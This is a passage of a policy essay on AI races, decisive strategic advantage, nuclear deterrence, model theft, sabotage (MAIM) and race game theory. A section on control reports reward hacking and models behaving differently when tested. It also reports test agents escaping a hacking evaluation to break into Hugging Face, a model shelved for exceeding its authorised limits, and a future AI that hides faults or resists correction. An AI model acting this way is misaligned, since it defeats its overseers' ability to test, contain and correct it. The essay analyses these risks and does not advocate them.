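Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts that AI progress may be gradual but still sees at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage. Many people expect AI to improve quickly but smoothly, in many projects that trade with each other and steal each other's ideas. They think no project would get far ahead, and that the others would unite against any that tried. Kokotajlo begins with Christiano's suggestion that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

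Kokotajlo compares countries using Elo ratings, which measure skill in chess. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the most powerful country would have had a 400-point advantage over the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to thirty years, and one project might achieve that.

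His comparison is weaker for recent decades. The United States of 2026 couldn't safely conquer the world of 1996, because Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads. Kokotajlo is also comparing whole countries. A country thirty years ahead has better factories, ships and trained crews, but a project a year ahead in AI starts with only better AI, and somebody still has to build the factories and ships and train the crews.

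No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, and sceptics doubt that one project could produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that a project could pull ahead without doing so. If the leading project makes 12 discoveries a year, nine others make 10 each, and every project publishes half of its discoveries, then 51 are published. Each project can use those and its own secrets, so the leader has 57 and each rival has 56. If the leader stops publishing, it still has 57 but each rival has only 50. Its advantage over each rival grows from one discovery a year to seven, although it makes only 12 per cent of the world's discoveries.

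This works because the rivals keep publishing. If they shared all their discoveries and hid them from the leader, they would have 90 a year and the leader would have 12. Kokotajlo expects such a coalition to be hard to organise, because he thinks AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. It would also have to stop leaks from nine organisations instead of one. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. That is true, but an alliance would then hold the power, which is much less worrying than one company dominating the world.

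Secrecy also costs money. A company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, while one that keeps it secret has to rely on investors. Kokotajlo noted in 2019 that AI companies often go years without a profit, and that DeepMind was losing about $1 billion a year. The sums are now much larger, so a company would find it harder to keep its best AI off the market for several years. It could still earn money by selling the AI's work while hiding how the AI was made, much as search engines sell advertising without revealing their algorithms. A government could pay for the project out of taxes.

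Kokotajlo describes his essay as an argument by analogy and says he isn't very confident in it. He does show that one project can pull ahead without out-innovating everyone else, but his 30 per cent figure is only a guess.

### The nuclear test

Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage from superintelligence would hold even against nuclear deterrents. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, nuclear deterrence requires that a country's leaders be able and willing to retaliate, that enough of its weapons survive an attack, and that the retaliation hurt the attacker in a way it cares about. An attacker could therefore try to kill the leaders, destroy the weapons or protect itself from the retaliation.

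Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Delaney considers a more speculative method, using tiny drones to set off small explosions that block the missiles from launching. He expects dozens of warheads might still get through.

James Fearon explains why he trusts nuclear deterrence in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, trucks, aircraft and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and other parts would all have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack.

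Suppose a country keeps 300 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three weapons survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Even if the attack is 99.9 per cent reliable, the chance that at least one weapon survives is about one in four. These figures hold only if each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. If all 300 depended on the same faulty software, one attack might disable them all.

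To prevent that, Fearon recommends stricter "air-gapping", which means keeping the computers that control the weapons disconnected from outside networks. Commanders could protect the remaining radio messages with strong encryption and random codes printed on paper. A cyberattack might still disable the weapons for a while, but the attacker would then have to destroy them or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the damage.

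Missile defence has a similar problem, because the defender has to stop nearly every warhead, while the other side can add decoys and choose routes at random so that even a superintelligence couldn't predict them. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could get around missile defences.

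Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, but he says nuclear war might not be among the five most serious problems in such a world. He also objects to answering every countermeasure by assuming the AI has another power. If people may assume any ability that physics allows, he argues, no policy can be safe, and even racing to get the AI first makes little sense because nobody could trust their own government with it.

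The defender would need time to put countermeasures in place, and a leader whose research was running ten times as fast might strike before they were ready. But the attacker would also need time to build its sensors, drones or interceptors. Some countermeasures, such as keeping more bombers in the air and moving launchers more often, would take much less time than building a worldwide system for finding submarines. Also, only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive. So Fearon's argument seems stronger than Aschenbrenner's, at least for the first years after someone builds superintelligence.

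An attacker that could find every submarine would also have to reveal this ability to make threats with it, and its rival would then start to work on countermeasures. If the attacker kept the ability secret, it could only launch a surprise attack, using a system it had never tested against the real target.

A slightly better chance that a first strike would succeed could still make a crisis more dangerous, though Fearon thinks it unlikely that a leader would start a nuclear war in cold blood because the odds had improved. A state that fears losing its weapons to a strike may also build more, which brings its own costs and dangers.

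Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from everything, but they can let a weak country deter a much stronger one. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion because its ruler cares more about his survival than the United States cares about removing him.

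A government seems less likely to risk nuclear war over a rival's economy growing to ten times the size of its own, or over computer failures whose cause nobody could prove. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI-controlled weapons such as small drones could also cause havoc without clearly crossing a nuclear red line. The leader in AI might thus become far more powerful than everyone else without giving them a good moment to retaliate. But this would take years, giving rivals time to improve their own AI, and the leader would not dominate them completely as long as they could still destroy its cities.

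### How rivals catch up

The quickest way to catch up is to steal the leader's model. At one byte per parameter, the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model from the first section would take up 100 gigabytes. An ordinary 100-megabit internet connection could copy it in a little over two hours.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels. At the highest, a company can resist even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They wrote in 2025 that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three, and that no quick fix would raise them to level four or five within a few months. In the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by the chips they have for adapting and running models.

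Theft of the leader's model could leave the leader with an ordinary lead instead of a decisive advantage, even though a stolen model soon goes out of date. Suppose the leader's research is running ten times as fast as before, and a rival needs a month to get the stolen model working. By then the leader is nearly six times as capable as it was at the time of the theft. But if the stolen model speeds up the rival's research just as much, the gap stays at about six times instead of growing to a thousand.

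The thief also needs chips. Delaney notes that China might not be competitive even with the same models, because it has less computing power.

Theft can also take years to produce results. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, but it tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up spying, since spies will still have to win people's trust and get jobs in the right places. He isn't sure, because AI could make spying easier or harder. If AI can break into computers as well as the recent cyber tests suggest, it could do some of the spying without human agents.

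A rival can copy part of a model's ability without stealing the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which it can often get by paying for access. A project could prevent this by keeping its best model to itself, but then it would lose the income from selling access.

Rivals also find or learn better methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a rival with a quarter of the leader's chips could repeat the leader's training run 16 months later, provided it knew the same methods. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), senior American officials said R1 had surprised them.

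Some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best of these were about four months behind the best models overall. If capability doubles every four months, anyone with enough chips can run a model half as capable as the leader's. Such comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so the gap may be larger if a company has a better model it hasn't released.

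These short lags are good evidence that a decisive advantage is unlikely while AI develops as it does now, with companies selling access and researchers changing jobs. They are weaker evidence about a secret national project, which might stop selling access and guard its staff closely. Companies that now publish their models might stop if they thought the models were militarily decisive. A four-month lag would also matter much more if automated research turned it into a thousandfold gap.

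### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up might try to hold the leader back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that this threat could keep the peace, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, which deters a state by threatening retaliation after it attacks. Under MAIM, a state that seems about to gain control of the world through AI would face sabotage even if it hadn't attacked anyone. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead alone.

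Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
2. China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down to avoid a world war.

He gives the first claim a probability of 70 per cent and each of the others 60 per cent if the previous ones are true, so the probability that all three are true is about 25 per cent. The same reasoning could apply to other pairs of countries, and Delaney thinks Russia might have even more reason to use sabotage because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

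China could start by hacking a training run or hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables. If that failed, it could kill leading researchers or fire missiles at the data centre. The most extreme step Delaney lists is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. Starting with small attacks would show the United States how seriously China took the matter and give both sides time to negotiate.

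Sabotage looks feasible because leading projects depend on a few enormous sites full of chips. If an attack delayed a project with a four-month lead by six months, its rival would be two months ahead, and the victim would have the same reason to attack back. Delaney expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI, which would make it easier for the United States to back down.

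Critics doubt that rivals would notice the decisive breakthrough in time. The AI Frontiers article points out that spies can count chips and data centres, but the breakthrough might be a better algorithm that runs on chips the leader already has. Rivals would also have to watch many laboratories, some spread across several sites. Even if they noticed the breakthrough, they might act too late. If capability doubled every 12 days, a government that took a month to confirm a report and choose a response would face an AI nearly six times as capable as the one its spies had described.

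False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose that five out of every hundred suspicious projects are about to produce a decisive AI, and that an intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of these but wrongly raises the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless ones. For every hundred projects, it would raise 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false. China might respond to a false alarm by bombing an American data centre that was only being used to answer customers' questions. If the agency demanded stronger evidence, it would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real dangers.

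*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that AI development has no clear red lines and that it can be hard to tell who carried out an attack. The leader could add a few more chips each month and never give its rivals an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that unclear limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country ever would.

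Even rivals who recognised the danger might fail to stop the leading project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines whether outsiders could detect and interrupt progress early enough to prevent smarter AI. The leader could move its work into underground data centres or train across many sites. But hardening sites would take time and money, and an attacker could claim to have hidden malicious code in the training run. The leader might then be afraid to trust its own AI with anything important.

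Supporters of MAIM also have to choose between security and visibility. Tighter security makes a model harder to steal, but it hides the leader's progress from rivals, who may attack if they fear the leader is close to superintelligence. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might therefore want companies not to adopt the highest level of security. This would also make the companies' most dangerous technology easier for criminals and terrorists to steal.

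*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics and repeats the original paper's claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. That seems more convincing than the idea that sabotage would be well aimed or bring about a stable peace. Poor information may make a government more likely to attack early, because by the time it had proof, it could be too late. The leader might therefore be most at risk of attack just before it gained a decisive advantage, when its rivals were frightened and could still act.

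Brundage worries about such a preemptive war. The superpowers took years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, but AI could change the balance within weeks or months. He would rather have governments agree on safety and security rules, check each other's compliance and threaten force only over extreme violations. Inspectors could count a country's advanced chips and ask what each large group of them had been used for. That would leave less computing power for a secret project, though inspectors might still miss a better algorithm.

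*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States concentrate on being able to withstand whatever AI its rivals build. The country would make its own AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled forces, regardless of who was ahead in AI. A country that could survive falling behind would have less reason to bomb a rival's data centre because of an uncertain report.

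## Who would want it, and whether the attempt would serve them

Premise 5 is that somebody able to try for superintelligence will want it. The evidence for this is unusually direct. Several founders of OpenAI argued by email about who should control AGI, years before anyone knew how to build it. A lawsuit between two of them later made the emails public.

### What the founders wrote

In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The two men helped to found OpenAI later that year. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

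In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed setting up a for-profit company to raise more money. OpenAI says Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, two of the other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned him that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had told them he didn't want to control the finished AGI, but that the negotiation had shown absolute control was extremely important to him.

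Another line from the emails, quoted in Futurism, gives OpenAI's goal as making the future good and avoiding "an AGI dictatorship". According to Sutskever and Brockman, Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. Musk's colleagues had the same fear about him. The talks failed, and Musk left, saying he would build his own competitor to Google. OpenAI dates the start of his company xAI to March 2023.

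The emails contain three easily confused motives: ambition for power itself, fear of what a rival would do with it, and the belief that the technology is safest in one's own hands. Fear of a rival is plain in what both Altman and Musk wrote. The evidence for ambition is weaker, because it comes from what colleagues said about Musk, and because someone who trusts nobody else with AGI would make the same demands as someone who wants to rule. OpenAI also published much of this material while defending itself against Musk in court and competing with his company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* adds that Musk had OpenAI researchers work on Tesla's self-driving software, which suggests an ordinary business motive as well.

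Builders with different motives would respond differently to a proposed halt. A builder motivated only by fear of a rival should accept one if the rival actually stops. A builder that trusts only itself will want to know that nobody less careful is continuing. An ambitious builder loses from any halt, even if everyone else complies.

### Which governments are racing

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. President Trump has since written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues report. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says that America is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win it.

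It is less clear what the government means by winning. On the website, it promises economic and security rewards to whoever builds the largest "ecosystem", and lists faster permits for data centres and exports of American chips and models. A country could win that contest without building anything smarter than a person. Neither Trump's Super Intelligence Force nor the Genesis Mission is an attempt to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be strange if it thought the next few years would decide who ruled the world.

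The case for an American crash programme has several parts that its supporters tend to run together. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, separates four claims:

- AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage.
- It would be good if the United States had that advantage.
- The United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the cost.
- Trying would be its best option even after its rivals reacted.

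Someone could accept the first three and still reject the last, because an American programme might prompt a Chinese one. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

Some evidence suggests that China isn't racing to build superintelligence. Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one priority among many and was mostly interested in particular applications. Rendall and colleagues don't see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if officials believe the story and regulate them lightly.

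Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute used this as an argument against the United States halting alone. Wu's plan shows that a large Chinese company wants superintelligence, or wants investors to think it does. The plan is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese state wants, though the state could take over such a company's work if it later decided to pursue superintelligence. A secret state programme would leave little public evidence, but it would need a great many chips, which China lacks.

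China seems more likely to be competing hard in AI generally than racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders may hear the American slogans and decide that they have to race, in which case the United States would have helped create the rival it feared. Premise 5 holds either way, because it requires only one able actor, and several companies say openly that superintelligence is their goal.

### Whether the AI would do what its owner wants

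An ambitious builder gets the leverage only if the AI obeys. That is the first half of premise 4, and it isn't guaranteed, because engineers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour they like, not by writing its goals line by line. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong.

The reward may be a poor measure of what the engineers want. If they reward a model whenever its code passes a test, it may learn to tamper with the test. A model may also behave well in training for reasons nobody knows, then behave differently when its circumstances change. Similarly, an accountant who keeps honest books during an audit may be honest or may just be careful. Leading AI models can now often tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes act differently, so good test results are less reassuring than they used to be.

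A superintelligence with the wrong goal could be dangerous without hating anyone. Money, computing power and copies of itself would help it achieve nearly any goal, and so would preventing people from switching it off. Its builders could make it as capable as they had hoped, and it could then use those capabilities against them.

Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In a review the same year, the researcher Rose Hadshar concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

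Two events in 2026 made the problem less theoretical. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scoring them. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

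Both events are good evidence that present methods don't give builders full control, even over AI well short of superintelligence. The first also shows that a leading company can fail to contain a system it knows to be a skilled hacker. Neither shows an AI pursuing power for a purpose of its own, and in both cases people found out and responded. The shelved model suggests that testing can catch some problems before release. But developers can't rely on finding and correcting problems if the AI can hide them or resist correction. A superintelligence might be able to do both, and nobody has tested a control method on one.

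The problem gets worse as the promised power grows. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start by assuming that superintelligence would defeat every other military, which is what makes a race attractive. An AI that can do that can also defeat its builder's military, so losing control of it would be as dangerous as losing the race. It would probably also have to improve very quickly to get that far ahead of everyone else's AI, leaving little time to find out whether the old methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that anyone who believes superintelligence would bring this much power should raise their estimate of the danger.

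This argument is weaker against a builder with smaller aims. A company that wants to sell the best AI engineers for a few years doesn't need an AI that could beat an army, and it can improve its models slowly enough to test them.

Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient AI might serve only the few people who control it. A democracy could therefore win the race and still fall to the kind of insider coup that Davidson and colleagues describe.

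### Handing over decisions on purpose

An owner can also give control away. In late 2026 people in the AI industry were arguing about "handoverism", the idea of deliberately letting AI systems take charge. Axios reported a view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, and said rival executives were objecting.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said he opposes government by AI, in an answer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi. Amodei compares it to autocracy, whose defenders have always claimed that it decides faster and better. Even if that were true, he says, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-government for it. He distinguishes government by AI from letting AI finish whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He is also wary of letting AI build its successors without meaningful human supervision, and says Anthropic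 doesn't expect that to be safe.

Mowshowitz accepts that this has been Amodei's consistent view, but doubts that anyone has a plan for keeping control of superintelligence. He thinks every alternative to handing over control, except not building superintelligence, is worse or unstable. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AI to monitor the rest. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also thinks the industry will quickly lose control if it continues on its present path.

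Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing tasks may be hard to maintain. Suppose a general and his enemy each have an AI that plans better than their staff. The general can overrule his AI, but he doesn't understand its reasons and usually regrets overruling it. After a year he approves everything it proposes. He still has formal authority, but very little influence over what his army does. An owner in that position would legally have the leverage described in premise 4, but might not have it in practice. Competition makes this more likely, because each side fears that the other will stop checking its AI's plans first.

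### How a race wears down precautions

Competition can also make builders less careful before they have a superintelligence. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much less careful the builders become.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity and e = 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

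The model then finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. The answer depends on μ, which says how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the whole difference between the best possible team and the worst. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
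|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, disaster becomes likelier with more teams, more enmity and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, just low enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Two moderately hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution, because a small cut in safety would improve their chances of winning too little to be worth the risk.

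The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that everyone can measure safety exactly and that caution always slows development, whereas some safety work makes an AI more useful. But its result about knowledge suggests that inspectors might make two racing states more reckless by telling them they were nearly level. Inspectors would do better to establish that neither state was racing.

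### When racing pays

A made-up example shows what a state should consider before it chooses. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, losing it at 10, a halt that both sides keep at 50, and loss of control at 0, whoever's AI it is. It has an even chance of winning, and the race ends in loss of control with probability r. Racing is then worth

(1 − r) × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10) = 55 × (1 − r).

This is more than 50 only if r is below about 9 per cent. Other odds and other values of losing give different limits:

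| Chance of winning | Limit if losing is worth 0 | If it is worth 10 | If it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | never worth racing | never worth racing | 14% |
| 50% | never worth racing | 9% | 23% |
| 70% | 29% | 32% | 37% |
| 90% | 44% | 45% | 46% |

A state's confidence that it would win matters most. On these values, a state that is 90 per cent sure of winning should accept almost an even chance of losing control, so overconfidence could be very dangerous. The race also becomes less attractive compared with a halt as the consequences of defeat get worse, so people who say that defeat would be intolerable are giving a reason to prefer a halt, as long as one is available.

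The motives from the OpenAI emails change the numbers in different ways. An ambitious ruler who values winning at 300 would race at even odds until the risk reached 68 per cent. A builder who trusts its own care may keep the values above but believe the risk is 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent. If several builders make honest guesses about the risk, the one with the lowest guess goes ahead, and that guess is likely to be too low. Rendall and colleagues call a similar problem the "unilateralist's curse".

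So far the example assumes that both sides keep the halt. Now suppose that either can break it, that a side racing alone is sure to win, and that the risk is the same however many race:

| | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 52 | 44 | 22 |
| Race while the rival halts | 95 | 80 | 40 |
| Halt while the rival races | 9.5 | 8 | 4 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, both sides would rather race than halt. At 20 per cent, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that those who argue for racing assume the real situation is one. At 60 per cent, each side does better by halting if its rival halts and by racing if its rival races, which is a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at 50 per cent, where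 winning alone is worth no more than a shared halt.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the real race is a trust dilemma, because a state that tried to win would have to survive a possible war, keep control of its AI and then preserve its own political system. Their payoff table has two numbers swapped. With those corrected, a shared halt is worth 10 to each side, a shared race 1, racing alone 2 and halting alone 0. A state should then halt if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. That would make verification easy, because inspectors would need to find out very little.

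The one-in-nine figure depends on winning alone being worth only 2. In another of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which would be just as bad. A state that cares only about survival would build. It would stop only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that China wouldn't build. The results differ because this example treats a safe victory as no worse than a halt, while the earlier one treats it as far worse. In the 60 per cent column of the invented example, the state needs to be 64 per cent sure of its rival.

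Whether inspectors could provide such confidence depends on what they can see. Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research, which finds that treaties fail when the inspections needed to check compliance would also reveal military secrets. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI because it would need the largest data centres. They acknowledge that this could change if training spread across many sites or needed less computing power. It is already hard to tell what the chips in a known data centre are doing.

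Inspectors could still help if the risk is only 20 per cent and each side is tempted to cheat. Suppose a state caught cheating gets an open race, worth 44. Cheating is then worth 80 if undetected and 44 if caught, so inspectors have to catch about five cheats in six to make cheating worth less than keeping to the halt.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad loss of control would have to be before two selfish states stopped voluntarily. In their model a state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses, with no risk. Racing improves its chance of winning against a state that pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, and disaster is worth −C to both sides.

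In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, each state races even if the other pauses. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits of superintelligence would make a pause easier to reach.

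Unequal states can end up in a less comfortable position, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose that the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved the same way, and that C is 2. The leader has little to gain by taking risks, so it pauses. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing, so it races.

The "pause" in these equations is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a ban, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence at the end, with no risk. A real moratorium might last for decades with no winner, and slow development might still go wrong. The 15 per cent is also a judgement drawn from surveys on other questions.

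Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since. They also cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals, and the United States' decision matters most.

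### The racers' best reply

Racers can accept this arithmetic and still say that nobody is offering them a shared halt. If China can't prove that it has stopped, the United States has to compare racing with stopping alone. In the invented example with a 20 per cent risk, racing is worth 44 and stopping alone is worth 8. Even if the rival took more care without competition and ran only a 10 per cent risk, stopping alone would be worth 9. Racing is worth more than that until its risk reaches 84 per cent.

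Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more general version. Suppose that whoever deploys superintelligence first has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that a failure harms both sides by an amount D. With the values used so far for winning and losing, deploying first is worth 80 − 0.2D and letting the rival do it is worth 8 − 0.2D. The difference is 72 however large D is, because both options include the same expected loss from failure. If D is 500, a rational state deploys even though it expects to lose 20, because it would expect to lose 92 by waiting. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". A larger D makes the region bigger, because deploying first then has a negative expected value in more cases but is still better than waiting.

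Tan expects that accidents short of total disaster won't slow such a race. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra while its competitors carried on is slight evidence against this. But withholding a model is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up on superintelligence.

The cancellation happens only if the rival will deploy regardless of what you do, and with the same risk. If your waiting makes the rival more likely to wait, D again counts in favour of waiting. Tan contrasts this result with a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race has started and cooperation can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. The evidence about China therefore matters a great deal. If Beijing isn't yet racing to superintelligence, Washington is still in that earlier situation and could make things worse by acting as though the race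 had started. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly object that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

Tan proposes to make whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the damage and to share the winner's prize with the loser. Sharing would work in principle because Roussel and colleagues' thresholds fall when losing is less bad. Both remedies depend on someone being able to make the winner pay. A legal claim is worthless if the winner has power over every court or if nobody survives, so players who expect either outcome have little reason to fear a claim.

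Careful builders would also be the most likely to observe a halt that nobody can verify, which would leave the least careful to keep building. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A country well ahead could also use part of its lead to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner recommends, which it couldn't do in a close race.

This is a strong argument against a one-sided promise to stop, but it has two weaknesses as an argument for racing. First, a comfortable lead is hard to keep if, as Katzke and Futerman argue, a rival that saw itself falling hopelessly behind might attack. A rival that still thought it could win might not attack, but then the race would be close and there would be no spare months for safety. Second, every builder can use the argument, and each new one that joins because it thinks the others are careless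 adds another team to the race. Altman used the argument about Google in 2015, and Musk later left OpenAI to build a competitor.

States could do some of the work that would make superintelligence safer without agreeing to halt development. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about keeping control. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would be harder with AI if a discovery about control also made models more capable, because a state would then be helping its rival catch up.
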